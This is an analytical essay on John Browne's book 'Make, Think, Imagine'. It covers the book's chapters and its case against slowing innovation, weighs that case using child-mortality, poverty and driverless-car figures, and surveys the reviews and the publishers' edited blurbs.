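# John Browne's "Make, Think, Imagine" (2019): its argument, structure and reception

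## John Browne, the making of the book and its ten chapters

*Make, Think, Imagine: Engineering the Future of Civilisation* (2019) is a book by John Browne, a British engineer who ran the oil company BP from 1995 to 2007. He argues that engineering underlies all human progress, and that people should respond to the harms of new technology with more engineering rather than by slowing down. The book's ten chapters range from Stone Age tools to space telescopes, and much of the material comes from Browne's conversations with people who were building new technology at the time.

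### Browne's career and his idea of engineering

Browne joined BP in 1966 as a university apprentice. He took a physics degree at Cambridge and a business degree at Stanford, headed BP's exploration company from 1989 and became chief executive in 1995. In 1997 he broke with the other oil companies over climate change by taking BP out of the Global Climate Coalition, a group that lobbied against environmentalists. According to The Engineer, a British trade magazine that interviewed him after he left, BP's stock-market value quadrupled under him and it became one of the largest companies in its industry. The magazine also mentions the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and the closure of its Prudhoe Bay oilfield in Alaska, after leaks, in 2006.

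He became president of the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2006. By the time the book appeared, he chaired the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, and the foundation behind the international Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. He was also UK chairman of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, as the investment manager Rathbones notes in *Lord Browne, Engineer, Author, Businessman*, and had sat in the House of Lords as an independent since 2001. These posts gave him access to almost anyone he wanted to interview, but they also mean that he is defending a profession he has led. His four earlier books are a memoir of his years in business, a history of science told through seven chemical elements, an argument for openness about sexuality at work, and a study, written with two co-authors, of how companies deal with society.

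Browne defines engineering as turning discoveries into things that people can use and want. He likens it to "a head with two sets of eyes", one pair on what science has found and the other on what customers and commerce demand. A turning point in his career, he says, was realising that a solution is incomplete until it yields something practical that people want. Software, medicines, infrastructure and cheap pens all qualify under this definition. He had held this broad view for years. When The Engineer asked whether the title "engineer" should have legal protection, he said no, because it is "a very big word" that already includes financial and even culinary engineers. This breadth matters for everything that follows because it makes it easier to find engineering behind any given advance.

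### The mood of 2018 and 2019

Browne was writing for a public that had grown suspicious of technology companies. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent, and the scandal was still going on when he finished the book. Bloomsbury opens its description of the book by asking whether social media has robbed people of their privacy, whether algorithms will grow too complex to control, whether robots will take people's jobs, and whether autonomous drones will hunt them down. The Financial Times, recommending the book as summer reading, called the public debate about technology "distinctly gloomy". That autumn a columnist reviewed it in Inside Higher Ed under the title *'Make, Think, Imagine' and the Current Anti-Tech Zeitgeist* (2019).

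Browne thinks there is more to the gloom than ignorance. According to American Scientist's review, he accepts that globalisation has left many people feeling disenfranchised, and he asks innovators to meet attacks on progress "with compassion and care". He wants them to recruit people who understand human hopes and fears, because first versions tend to be imperfect and some do damage. He aims to restore confidence, partly through history and partly by showing how people can prevent or counteract abuses and unintended consequences.

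### How Browne made the book

Browne interviewed about a hundred people. Some are famous, such as Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and the geneticist Craig Venter. Others work in archaeology, philosophy, economics, robotics or synthetic biology. Browne had already met or worked with most of them, according to American Scientist, and all are high achievers. A sample gathered this way over-represents people whose inventions worked, which may partly explain why the interviewees are hopeful.

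Ben Martynoga, a neuroscientist turned science writer, worked with Browne on the research. According to The Spectator's *Towards a technological utopia* (2019), the two men shared the interviewing. Browne also visited NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), Google's campus and a 3D-printing works in the north of England. In museum collections he looked at a Stone Age axe, an astrolabe, some of the earliest printed books and a handmade eighteenth-century watch. The book has more than fifty pages of endnotes.

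Bloomsbury published the 432-page hardback in London on 30 May 2019. Pegasus Books published the American edition in late summer. Its distributor, Simon & Schuster, dates the hardback to 27 August and the e-book to 28 August, while Kirkus Reviews gives 3 September. Bloomsbury shortened the subtitle to *The Future of Civilisation* for its paperback of 11 June 2020, which has a new afterword. Pegasus kept the original subtitle for its paperback in January 2021.

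### The ten chapters

The first chapter, "Progress", is about long-run gains in health, wealth, freedom, knowledge and safety. Browne thinks these gains come from connecting ideas across fields, trying things out and learning from failures. Some of his examples are political. He notes that the civil rights movement needed microphones and radio to carry its message, and that a democracy needs a reliable way to count votes. Both examples present engineering as something freedom requires, but not as its cause.

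In "Make", Browne traces manufacturing from stone tools through bespoke watchmaking and the assembly line to industrial robots and 3D printing. He also covers mass customisation, in which a factory produces goods in volume but fits each one to its buyer. He insists that physical engineering still matters in an age of software, because tackling climate change, poverty and poor transport requires building physical things.

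"Think" is about machines that help people think, from Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, to microprocessors, quantum computing and the neural networks behind recent AI. Browne also covers the pen, and Publishers Weekly's review of *Make, Think, Imagine* mentions the Bic ballpoint among the past triumphs he describes. It is a good example of his definition, a device that works nearly every time and costs next to nothing.

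"Connect" covers communication and networks. Browne starts with cuneiform tablets and the first alphabets, and discusses the printing press at length. He points out that printed pictures mattered as well as printed words, because they let people copy scientific and technical diagrams. When an interviewer asked him for the most important technological advance in history, he chose the scripts and tools that people use to write, keep records and calculate. He is more guarded about the internet, and grants that it divides people as well as connecting them.

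The chapter "Build" covers architecture and city planning. It begins with the Maya and their hydraulic cement, which sets under water. The architects Norman Foster, Frank Gehry and Richard Rogers appear, along with Tristram Carfrae of the engineering firm Arup, who talks about what architects might do with computers in the future. The environmentalist Peter Head describes China's "sponge cities", where planners use porous materials and planting so that the ground can soak up rain. This also makes the cities more pleasant to live in.

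"Energise" covers the subject Browne knows best. He interviewed people at MIT, at Culham (the British centre for fusion research), at solar-cell laboratories in Oxford, and at the Vatican, where the Pope had called a conference. He expects the world to use more energy, and he says that the share supplied by oil and gas will depend on effective incentives to use less carbon. Governments create such incentives, so in this case engineering alone does not settle the outcome.

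"Move" covers transport. Browne describes research on lightweight batteries that could power rows of small propellers on an aircraft at cruising altitude. He also expects hydrogen cars to spread. England had hardly any places to refuel them in 2019, but he replies that it had only one petrol pump in 1919.

"Defend" covers gunpowder and nuclear bombs, but also satellites, cybersecurity and the chronometer, the precise clock that let sailors work out their longitude. According to Kirkus Reviews (2019), Browne is cautiously hopeful, arguing that the world is growing less violent despite nuclear weapons and that the old threat of mutual destruction is giving way to one of mutual disruption through cyberwarfare and terrorism.

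"Survive" covers medicine and public health. Browne discusses inventions such as surgical robots, and he expects genetic engineering, large datasets and better imaging to lengthen lives, though not immediately.

The last chapter, "Imagine", covers the most ambitious projects of the day, including attempts to map the brain, advanced AI, and the Stanford particle accelerator that physicists use to study matter. It also covers the James Webb Space Telescope, which was still on the ground when Browne wrote and has been sending back images since 2022. Browne ends by worrying that engineering, his own profession, is splitting into specialisms and losing touch with design. One of his interviewees complains that scientists get credit that engineers have earned.

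### Robert Langer and the rod in the tumour

The visit to Robert Langer, a chemical engineer at MIT, shows how Browne develops a subject when he has space. He starts with Langer's office, where framed awards cover the walls, and his record of more than a thousand patents and some thirty companies, one of which has failed. He next explains the problem in plain terms, which is that a medicine works only if it reaches the right part of the body, in the right state, at the right time. He then picks out one invention.

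Doctors often have to find the right chemotherapy for a patient by trying drugs, most of them poisonous, one after another over weeks. The device from Langer's laboratory is a resin rod slightly smaller than a grain of rice, with dozens of reservoirs cut into it, each holding a different drug. A doctor inserts it into the tumour through a needle, and each drug seeps into the tissue next to it. A day later, a slightly wider needle removes the rod with a sleeve of tumour cells, and technicians check which drug has killed the most. Browne says the latest version can hold up to a hundred drugs and could transform cancer care if the trials succeed.

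Langer tells Browne that engineers are broader than scientists who spend their careers on a single gene or microbe. Browne recalls that funders rejected Langer's first nine grant applications in the 1970s, then concludes that engineers have contributed to every medical success, because somebody engineered every pill and every device. That is almost automatically true under his definition of engineering, so the story of the rod is more persuasive than the generalisation.

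The story is also one-sided. In the excerpt published by the Queen Elizabeth Prize, which Langer won in 2015, nobody from outside the laboratory assesses the device. Browne calls the device one of Langer's inventions, but the Koch Institute's *Personalized Drug Device Enters Clinical Trials*, an announcement from Langer's own institute at MIT, credits its development to Oliver Jonas, a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratories of Langer and Michael Cima.

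The trials Browne was waiting for have gone reasonably well, but slowly. Massachusetts General Hospital's *First-in-Human Trial* summarises the first in lung cancer, which had five patients. Surgeons implanted 14 rods during operations and recovered 13; the other stayed in the patient and did no harm. Each rod carried minute doses of 12 drugs or combinations, each released over a separate patch of tissue about 0.3 millimetres across so that the tests did not overlap. The tumours differed markedly in what they responded to. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Microdevices Implanted into Tumors Offer New Way to Treat Brain Cancer* (2023) reported on the technique's use in six patients with glioma, a brain tumour that is very hard to treat. The rods stayed in for two to three hours, tested up to 20 drugs at once and caused no adverse effects.

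The device looks safe in small numbers of people, but nobody has yet shown that it picks the right drug. The glioma team wrote in their paper, quoted in GEN's *Human brain tumor implant can guide personalized therapies*, that larger studies are needed to confirm that a response around the rod predicts a response in the patient. Adam Kibel, a surgeon who is testing a version in prostate cancer, compares the method to trying antibiotics on a bacterial sample. He would like to tell patients in advance whether a drug will work, but "we're not there yet", he says in Mass General Brigham's *How a Neoadjuvant Microdevice Could Transform Treatment of Prostate Cancer*. A trial in kidney cancer that has spread includes prediction, but only as an exploratory aim behind safety and feasibility, according to the National Cancer Institute. That trial was still recruiting in May 2026 and has a target of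 20 patients, according to DecenTrialz's *Pilot Study of an Implantable Microdevice for Drug Response Evaluation*, a copy of its registry entry.

The procedure in these trials also differs from the one Browne described. In his account, one needle inserts the rod and another removes it, which would suit a patient whose doctors are still choosing a treatment. In the lung, brain, prostate and kidney trials, the patients were already due for surgery on the tumour, and surgeons removed the rod during the operation. The results can therefore guide only the treatment that follows surgery. The human trials have also used up to about 20 drugs, rather than a hundred.

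Langer also hoped the rod would speed up the development of new cancer drugs by allowing low-risk tests in patients. This has partly happened, but in animals. *An in vivo platform to jointly monitor cellular and metabolic responses* (2026) describes experiments with an 18-reservoir version in mice with breast tumours. Charles River's *Enhancing Tumor Studies with Microdevice Technologies* advertises the technology, which a company called Kibur Medical offers to drug developers for laboratory studies.

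## The argument that innovation should not be slowed

Browne's hopes for Langer's rod are one case of a general argument, which he makes in the opening chapter. It has five steps:

1. Life has improved enormously.
2. Engineering made the improvement possible, although it was not the only cause.
3. Every engineered product also does some harm, whether or not its makers intended it.
4. Such harm can "almost always be counteracted or prevented".
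5. Slowing innovation would therefore make everyone worse off, and the precautionary principle is the wrong response to risk.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against possible serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. Few people would deny that life has improved or that products do harm. People disagree mostly about how much follows from engineering's contribution to that improvement, and about the words "almost always".

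### How far life has improved

Browne relies on four measures: child mortality, life expectancy, extreme poverty and literacy. All four have improved, as he says, but the latest official figures show that the gains have been much slower or have stopped since about 2015, which is a problem for his argument.

In 1950 nearly one child in four died before the age of five, according to Parrou and Kraus (2026) in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, an analysis for the anti-poverty campaign ONE. By 2024 it was one in 27. But the death rate fell by 3.9 per cent a year between 2000 and 2015 and by only 1.5 per cent a year after that, according to UNICEF's *Child survival*. If the earlier pace had lasted, the rate in 2024 would have been about 30 deaths per 1,000 births instead of 37.4, and nearly a million fewer children would have died that year.

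Global life expectancy rose from 46.4 years in 1950 to 73.8 in 2026, according to United Nations figures reproduced in StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026). But it fell by about 3.8 years between 1958 and 1960, during the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, and the Covid-19 pandemic at its peak reversed nearly a decade of gains. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts life expectancy in 2023 still slightly below its 2019 level.

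Browne says that nearly three quarters of humanity lived in extreme poverty in 1950. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, reports a lower current World Bank estimate of around 60 per cent. Mahler counts people living on less than $3 a day and warns that the figures for the early decades are very uncertain. By either estimate, the fall to about 10 per cent today is huge. However, according to the United Nations' *No poverty*, the share has dropped by only three percentage points since 2015, and some 826 million people remain below the line. Mahler calculates that if countries stay on their present paths, the share will rise to about 15 per cent by 2050.

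Adult literacy rose from 86 per cent in 2015 to 88 per cent in 2024, according to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Yet the number of children and young people out of school has gone up seven years in a row, to 273 million.

This slowdown matters to Browne's argument because engineers kept inventing things after 2015. Most of the children who still die could survive with "proven, low-cost interventions" and decent health care, according to UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows*. Mahler finds that 33 of the 43 countries not on course to bring their extreme poverty rate down to 10 per cent by 2050 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. The useful products mostly exist already, but other obstacles keep people from getting them.

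Browne can accept all this, since he never says that engineering was the only cause of progress. He could add that some products are cheap and simple enough to spread despite a bad government, as mobile phones did in countries where the state telephone company had never laid enough lines. That reply is fair and probably covers many cases, but it supports making cheaper and simpler products for poor countries, which is a narrower aim than faster innovation in general.

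### Whether more engineering is better

Browne's claim that progress needs engineering doesn't establish how much engineering it needs, just as crops need rain but too much can ruin them. To conclude that innovation should not be slowed, he has to show that the products a slowdown would delay would do more good than harm. His evidence is the overall benefit of all products so far, which combines sewers and antibiotics with leaded petrol and asbestos. That overall benefit can be large even if people would have been better off without many of the products.

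Browne's best reply is that nobody can sort the good from the bad beforehand. *Making physical things in a digital world*, his essay for Rathbones, gives the useful example of satellite navigation. Farming, share trading, mobile networks and power grids all depend on it, but people could build these uses only once the satellites were working in orbit. An official who weighed costs against benefits before the first launch could not have counted most of the benefits. If innovation has done so much good overall, and the good is so hard to tell from the bad in advance, it seems reasonable to start from a presumption in favour of going ahead.

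It is less clear that the presumption should be strong. The same official could not have foreseen that a fault or a jammed signal would one day threaten all those systems at once. People can fail to foresee harms as well as benefits, so a sensible presumption has to give way to evidence about a particular product.

Browne's wide definition of engineering creates another problem for his argument, because it covers seat belts, smoke filters and safety tests as well as the products that make them necessary. A government that holds back a new chemical until toxicologists have tested it is delaying one piece of engineering so that another can be done. Someone could therefore agree with everything Browne says about the value of engineering and still want a particular product to wait for the safety work. Browne partly concedes this. According to American Scientist, he recognises that people must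 balance innovation against preserving a stable society, and it seems hard to do that without sometimes slowing innovation.

### Whether people can repair the harm

The ozone layer is about as good an example as Browne could find for his argument. Chemists developed CFCs as safe coolants for refrigerators, other scientists found that the gases were destroying the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light, and manufacturers came up with substitutes. The layer is now slowly recovering. But governments created the demand for those substitutes when they agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit CFCs, and later to phase them out.

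Two of Browne's examples, climate change and drug-resistant bacteria, fit his argument less well. Both were unsolved when he wrote and remain so. He can say that the remedies are on their way, but without a deadline no harm could count against his claim, because repaired harms would count as successes and all the others as unfinished work.

Climate change also shows that people may fail to stop a harm even when they are able to. In the Rathbones essay, Browne calls for new energy sources and distribution networks on a huge scale. Engineers know how to build much of this, but whether anyone pays for it depends on government incentives. To conclude that nobody should slow innovation, Browne needs the stronger claim that people will repair the damage, soon enough and at a cost they can bear.

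Part of the remedy for drug resistance is to prescribe fewer antibiotics, because their use causes bacteria to evolve resistance. Vaccines and faster diagnostic tests also help. New drugs help for a while, but bacteria evolve resistance to them too once doctors prescribe them widely.

Browne has a good answer to part of this. If the world stopped inventing today, it would still have coal plants and resistant bacteria, and it would lose its best hope of replacing the plants and killing the bacteria. More engineering is usually at least part of the remedy for harm already under way. But this answer does not apply to a product that has not been released, because its makers can prevent the harm completely by waiting. Waiting would mean losing the product's benefits in the meantime. That loss is real, but people can estimate it and compare it with the harm.

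The size of the harms also matters. Browne stresses that engineers learn from failures, but they can do so only if somebody is left who is able to learn. This works for bridges and much less well for nuclear war or an engineered virus. Suppose people can repair 99 of every 100 harms, and the remaining one is a thousand times as bad as each of the others. "Almost always" would then be accurate, but the exception would still do about ten times as much damage as all the others combined.

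### Strong and weak precaution

Browne uses these premises to argue against the precautionary principle. If every product does some harm, no inventor can prove that a new one is safe, so a rule requiring proof of safety would block every new product, including remedies for harms people already suffer.

This is a good objection to the strong versions. Under the World Charter for Nature, for example, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, an activity "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand its possible adverse effects on nature. Hardly any activity would meet that standard, and building wind farms would not. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a related objection, that a strong rule forbids every option at once. Banning a medicine also carries risks, so the rule would forbid both the medicine and the ban.

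Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at the UN's environmental summit in 1992, is much milder. It applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, where governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. It does not require a ban or proof that a product is safe. A government could comply by monitoring a product, taxing it or funding research into substitutes. Browne's objection does not apply to a rule of this kind.

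Browne himself once argued for a weak form of precaution, and it is one of the things people most admire him for. In a speech at Stanford in May 1997, he said that the time to consider policy on climate change was when nobody could any longer discount a link with greenhouse gases, not when scientists had conclusively proved it.

The best defence of Browne is that mild rules tend to become stricter in use. Officials can expect public blame for approving a harmful product but seldom get any for delaying a good one, because the people who would have benefited usually do not know it. The terms "serious" and "cost-effective" in Principle 15 are vague enough for a nervous regulator to stretch. If this happens, though, the obvious correction is to make regulators account for the benefits lost through delay, which a government can do while keeping Principle 15.

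### What Browne wants instead

Browne wants society to agree on how much risk it will accept, since no product is free of risk. He wants innovators to consult people unlike themselves, who may notice uses and dangers that engineers alone would miss. He also wants innovators to be honest with the public about what could go wrong, and the public to put pressure on companies that behave badly.

His example of a company that needs such pressure is Facebook, which he compares with Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's near-monopoly. The journalist Ida Tarbell exposed Standard Oil's methods in a series of magazine articles that began in 1902. Browne led BP when it merged in 1998 with one of Standard Oil's descendants, Amoco, formerly Standard Oil of Indiana.

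The comparison is a good one, but it supports regulation at least as much as public pressure. Tarbell made readers angry, but Standard Oil survived their anger. The Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, under an antitrust law that Congress had passed 21 years earlier. Tarbell could work from court records and the testimony of ruined competitors, who knew exactly what Standard Oil had done to them. Most Facebook users caught up in the Cambridge Analytica scandal had no such knowledge. Public pressure works best when somebody can force a company to disclose what it is doing and a suitable law already exists.

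Browne presents his position as a middle way between blind optimism, the belief that technology will turn out well whatever people do, and fatalism, the belief that it will turn out badly regardless. He thinks the result depends on the choices of engineers, companies and the public. Compared with his allies, he is no blind optimist. The reviewer in *American Scientist* contrasts him with Matt Ridley, whose *How Innovation Works* (2020) also attacks the precautionary principle. Ridley sees no good scientific argument against fracking or vaping, while the reviewer credits Browne with giving serious weight to risks.

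Still, the middle way is in some tension with his conclusion that innovation should not be slowed. Agreeing on an acceptable risk takes time, as does consulting people and acting on what they say, so doing these things before a product goes on sale delays it. Browne's practical advice is therefore closer to weak precaution than his attack on the principle suggests.

### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

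People can also set the acceptable level of risk too low. Amnon Shashua, who runs the Israeli driving-technology company Mobileye, thinks the public will accept automated driving only if it is a thousand times safer than human driving. If cars twice as safe as human drivers were ready now, a country that waited for Shashua's standard would be making this mistake.

NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* that 36,640 people died on American roads that year. Cars twice as safe would halve that number, so each year of waiting would mean 18,320 more deaths. TRL (2026), a transport research company, reports a final count of 1,538 deaths in Great Britain in 2025, so waiting there would mean 769 more deaths a year. Cars that met the thousandfold standard would cut the American total to about 37.

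The calculation depends on several generous assumptions. One is that automated cars take over all driving at once. If they did a tenth of it, they would save about 1,800 American lives a year. Another is that they protect pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as they protect their own passengers. A third is that people travel no further than they do now. If cheap and restful journeys doubled the distance driven, deaths would return to 36,640.

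The calculation also depends on the assumption that human driving would not get safer during the wait. American road deaths fell by 6.7 per cent in 2025, but the rate was still 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). NHTSA gives a rate of 1.08 for 2014, so there was no improvement per mile between those years, which makes this assumption more reasonable than the others.

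"Twice as safe" also depends on which drivers the car is compared with. The American rate is equivalent to 11 deaths per billion miles, and TRL gives about four for Britain. A car twice as safe as the average American driver would have a rate of 5.5, which would make British roads more dangerous. The comparison is rough because the two countries have different roads and traffic, but it shows why a country would have to set the standard against its own drivers.

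Even with these reservations, waiting would do great harm, and Browne's argument is most convincing here. A company could also hardly prove that it had met the thousandfold standard. At the American rate of about one death per 91 million miles, a car a thousand times safer would have one death per 91 billion. To be 95 per cent confident of such a rate from road experience alone, a company would need about 273 billion miles without a death, roughly a twelfth of all the driving Americans do in a year. The cars would have to be common before anyone could show that they were safe enough to allow. For cars twice as safe, about 550 million miles without a death would be enough.

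Shashua, however, is predicting how the public would react, and arithmetic does not refute that prediction. If people would turn against automated cars after a few widely reported deaths, an early launch could backfire. Cars that met his standard would save about 36,600 American lives a year, twice as many as the cars available now, so a backlash that delayed them by one year would cancel out the lives saved by two years of the early launch. The case for going ahead depends on whether people would tolerate some 18,000 deaths a year involving machines because human drivers would have caused twice as many, which engineers cannot decide for them.

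## Reviews in the press and the response of engineering bodies

Few reviewers disputed Browne's conclusion that people should not slow innovation. They argued more about how well he supported it, and they disagreed sharply about whether the book is deep or superficial. The fullest British review, by Simon Winchester, was also one of the first. It was the lead book review in The Spectator of 25 May 2019, five days before the book was published.

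### Simon Winchester on energy and Asia

Winchester, a British author of popular histories, had published a book about precision engineers the year before. He opens his review by mocking the "rebranding" of Browne since his exit from BP, which he says has come through a steady supply of honours, board seats and flattering journalism. But he thinks this book much better than Browne's earlier ones, calls it "an engaging and stimulating trek" and praises the writing. He enjoys the chapters on building and transport. He finds Foster, Gehry and Rogers obvious choices for a chapter on architecture and is glad that it includes less famous people too. He tires of hearing about Browne's privileged life, including his many flights on Concorde and his London house with no unnecessary switches.

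Winchester had expected the energy chapter to be the best but found it "a disappointing stream of platitudes". By 2019 almost anyone in the oil industry could have agreed with Browne that the share of oil and gas would depend on incentives. People disagree about how strong the incentives should be and who should pay for them, and Winchester wanted a bolder answer from someone who had run BP and then led a fracking business for years.

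Winchester's main complaint, a "near-fatal flaw" in his words, is that almost everyone Browne consulted is white and western. Hardly any Chinese, Korean or Japanese engineers appear, although China had overtaken America in patent applications, with Japan and South Korea not far behind. Winchester knew the subject well, having written a biography of Joseph Needham, the Cambridge scholar who documented how the Chinese pioneered printing, gunpowder and the compass. Browne mentions Needham too, so Winchester wonders whether Browne was unaware of what Chinese engineers were now doing or unwilling to tell his readers.

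Browne almost certainly knew this, since he chaired Huawei's British board. He does describe China's sponge cities, but relies on a British environmentalist to explain them. The patent figures are weaker evidence than Winchester suggests, because Chinese authorities were subsidising applications at the time, but his point doesn't depend on them.

The omission does little damage to Browne's history, because more Chinese examples would only have given him more evidence that progress needs engineering. It matters more for the question of whether to slow down. If one country holds back a technology and China does not, the first country may give up the benefits and still suffer some of the harms. Browne could have used this to support his own side, but readers would need to know what Chinese engineers and officials were planning to judge how good the argument is.

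### Other British notices and the Financial Times prize

The New Statesman's *NS Recommends* (2019) reviewed the book in one paragraph on 14 June. The reviewer mentions intrusive social media and the first death caused by a self-driving car, asks whether it is time for a slowdown, and reports that Browne "cogently argues" against one, without otherwise evaluating the book.

Brian Clegg, a British science writer, was less impressed and gave the book three stars on a website that reviews popular science. He agrees that the message matters, because the British long looked down on engineering as mechanical work done for profit, and some still do. But he thinks Browne has stretched an article into a book. The history reminded him of walking round a museum gallery, with plenty of information, much of it dull. He compares the book with Jacob Bronowski's *The Ascent of Man* (1973), a history of human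 achievement, and says Browne lacks Bronowski's humanity, style and humility. Browne's trips to laboratories and factories struck him as more like royal visits than a writer's research.

Clegg still calls the book essential reading for politicians, who in his view too often have an arts background or dislike capitalism. He also thinks the history of energy is one of the best parts. This probably doesn't contradict Winchester, who complains about what Browne says of energy's future.

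The Financial Times was the book's warmest supporter in the British press. Its summer recommendation, as quoted by Bloomsbury, called the book "a much-needed antidote to pervasive pessimism". Lionel Barber, then the paper's editor, called it "a much-needed antidote to the drift and pessimism" of advanced democracies in a separate endorsement. The wording is so similar that one probably drew on the other, or Barber wrote both, so the two are better counted as one opinion.

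In August 2019 the book reached the longlist for the £30,000 Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year prize. It was Browne's second time on the longlist, according to The Bookseller (2019). The organisers chose 16 titles from more than 400. Several of the other books expressed far more worry about technology than Browne's did, including Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, an attack on how Google and Facebook extract personal data, and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, about keeping AI under human control.

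A place on the longlist is a distinction, but quality was not the only criterion. Andrew Hill, the Financial Times editor who had helped run the award from the start, told Five Books (2019) that the first stage aims for a list with enough range. A cheerful book about engineering would have added to that range. Barber chaired the judges who then chose the shortlist of six, but they left out Browne's book, so Barber's endorsement evidently was not enough to get it shortlisted.

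The prize went to Caroline Criado Perez's *Invisible Women*, which describes how designers have repeatedly left women out of their data, sometimes with dangerous results. The book gives evidence that innovators often fail to consult people unlike themselves, which Browne advises them to do.

### Reviews abroad

American trade reviewers, who write mainly for booksellers and librarians, were divided. The Kirkus reviewer, in a favorable review published in June, calls the book a "mostly optimistic forecast" and highlights Browne's history of complaints about new technology. Socrates said writing would destroy memory, and later critics said the printing press would flood the world with nonsense. Browne grants that both had a point but thinks the benefits were greater. He likewise answers fears of mass unemployment by saying that people have predicted it since the 1960s, while automation has created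 far more jobs than it has eliminated.

The reviewer at Publishers Weekly was harsher in July, calling the book a "rather superficial survey" with little new in it. Browne mentions drawbacks, such as satellite navigation making people worse at finding their own way, but the reviewer thought both enthusiasts and sceptics would wish he had explored the controversies further.

Joshua Kim, who reviewed the book for Inside Higher Ed, enjoys optimistic histories of technology and thinks engineering courses, in which students and professors build things together, are the best model for university teaching. He ran digital learning projects at Dartmouth College, according to Dartmouth's *EdTech and ‘All the Birds in the Sky’* (2016). Kim enjoyed the personal passages that irritated Winchester and Clegg, and suspects that Browne would make a fascinating dinner guest. But he reports "with regret" that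 the book "never entirely comes together", because Browne tries to cover too much. Like Winchester, he had hoped for a serious treatment of energy's future and felt that Browne only skimmed it.

The Wall Street Journal's reviewer called the book "a sturdy and useful product", and the reviewer for CHOICE, a magazine for academic librarians, recommended it to all readers. Browne's American publisher, Pegasus, selected both remarks for the paperback and would have left out any reservations.

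In *Towards A Better Future* (2019), a review for the Indian journal *The Book Review*, Kazim Rizvi finds it refreshing to read about technology without talk of apocalypse. He takes Browne to mean that societies can avoid both optimism and pessimism by setting up institutions that hold innovators to account. This reading emphasizes regulation more than the publisher's line about not putting the brakes on, and it fits Browne's practical advice better.

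### Whether the book is deep or superficial

The most favorable review, in American Scientist in 2020, calls Browne's book more thoughtful, analytical and deeply researched than Matt Ridley's *How Innovation Works*. Kim and Publishers Weekly call Browne's book superficial. These verdicts are compatible because the reviewers were comparing the book with different things.

Kim was thinking of readers who already know something about self-driving cars or AI, and Browne could hardly have satisfied them in the space he had. Without its notes, the book has about 380 pages, or about 38 per chapter. "Defend" covers six large subjects, from gunpowder to robots, in about six pages each. Even if Browne had written only about his hundred or so interviewees, each would have had less than four pages. The published excerpt about Robert Langer, one of his fuller portraits, is about 700 words long.

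The reviewer in American Scientist compared Browne only with Ridley, whose book did not set a very high standard. Ridley provides no notes, only a short bibliography for each chapter, so readers cannot easily check his claims. The reviewer checked his claim that Americans now spend only about 10 per cent of their lives working and found that it assumed a 40-hour week and several weeks of holiday. Salaried Americans worked an average of 49 hours a week in 2014.

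Browne goes deeper than Ridley on some subjects but not all. He discusses the printing press at length, while Ridley gives it a few sentences. However, Ridley covers the steam engine in detail, starting with Thomas Newcomen and others who worked on it before James Watt, whereas Browne, according to Kirkus, skims the Industrial Revolution. The comparison mainly shows that Browne did more research and took risks more seriously.

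The shallowness matters more for one of Browne's claims than for the other. He needs many examples to show that engineering is behind most of what people value, so a broad survey is sensible there. But it is poor support for his claim that people can almost always prevent or counteract the harm it causes. He would have done better to follow a few of the hardest cases through, asking who noticed the harm, who paid to repair it, how long the repair took and what was lost in the meantime.

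The complaint in Publishers Weekly is therefore more damaging than Kim's. The reviewer's example is fracking, in which drillers pump fluid into rock to release gas. Browne judges it safe "when performed carefully", but adds that statistics cannot settle such an emotional question. He had chaired Cuadrilla, the company that led the search for shale gas in Lancashire. In November 2019, a few months after the book came out, the British government halted fracking in England because of earth tremors near Cuadrilla's site. Browne could reply that careful drilling would have avoided the tremors, so the halt does not prove him wrong. But his judgement then depends on how anyone can tell in advance whether a company is being careful enough, and the reviewer was right to want more on that.

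Winchester, Clegg, Kim and the Publishers Weekly reviewer all found serious faults in the book, but none of them argued that some technologies should be delayed, so Browne's most controversial claim received little criticism.

### How the publishers altered two verdicts

Bloomsbury quotes Winchester's review in The Spectator as calling the book "Worthy and intelligent". The phrase comes from a reference to "the most serious shortcoming of this otherwise worthy and intelligent book", which introduces his main complaint. Bloomsbury put the phrase at the end of a longer quotation for the hardback, assembled from different parts of the review, and kept only the phrase for the paperback.

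Bloomsbury made another change in the longer passage. Winchester had called the book a "very much more significant and satisfactory volume" than Browne's earlier books, which he describes as a confessional book and a pair of "politely received business advice manuals". Bloomsbury shortened this to "[A] significant and satisfactory volume", turning a comparison with books he thought little of into unqualified praise.

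Pegasus made a similar change to a quotation from the review in American Scientist. The reviewer had written that Browne's book "is more thoughtful, analytical, insightful" and so on than Ridley's. Pegasus replaced "more" with an ellipsis, which removed the comparison.

The second alteration is fairly harmless, because the reviewer expresses admiration for the book elsewhere in the review. The first is worse, because someone who saw only the quotation wouldn't know that Winchester had found a near-fatal flaw in the book. Bloomsbury didn't invent the praise, though, since he did think the book worthy and intelligent.

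Some of the other quotations are also less informative to a buyer than they seem. Pegasus includes a passage from Forbes that describes Browne's idea of engineering but gives no opinion of the book. It also quotes Kirkus on "today's unprecedented pace of change", which appears word for word at the start of the publishers' description. The Kirkus reviewer probably took the phrase from there, in which case Pegasus was quoting the publishers' own publicity.

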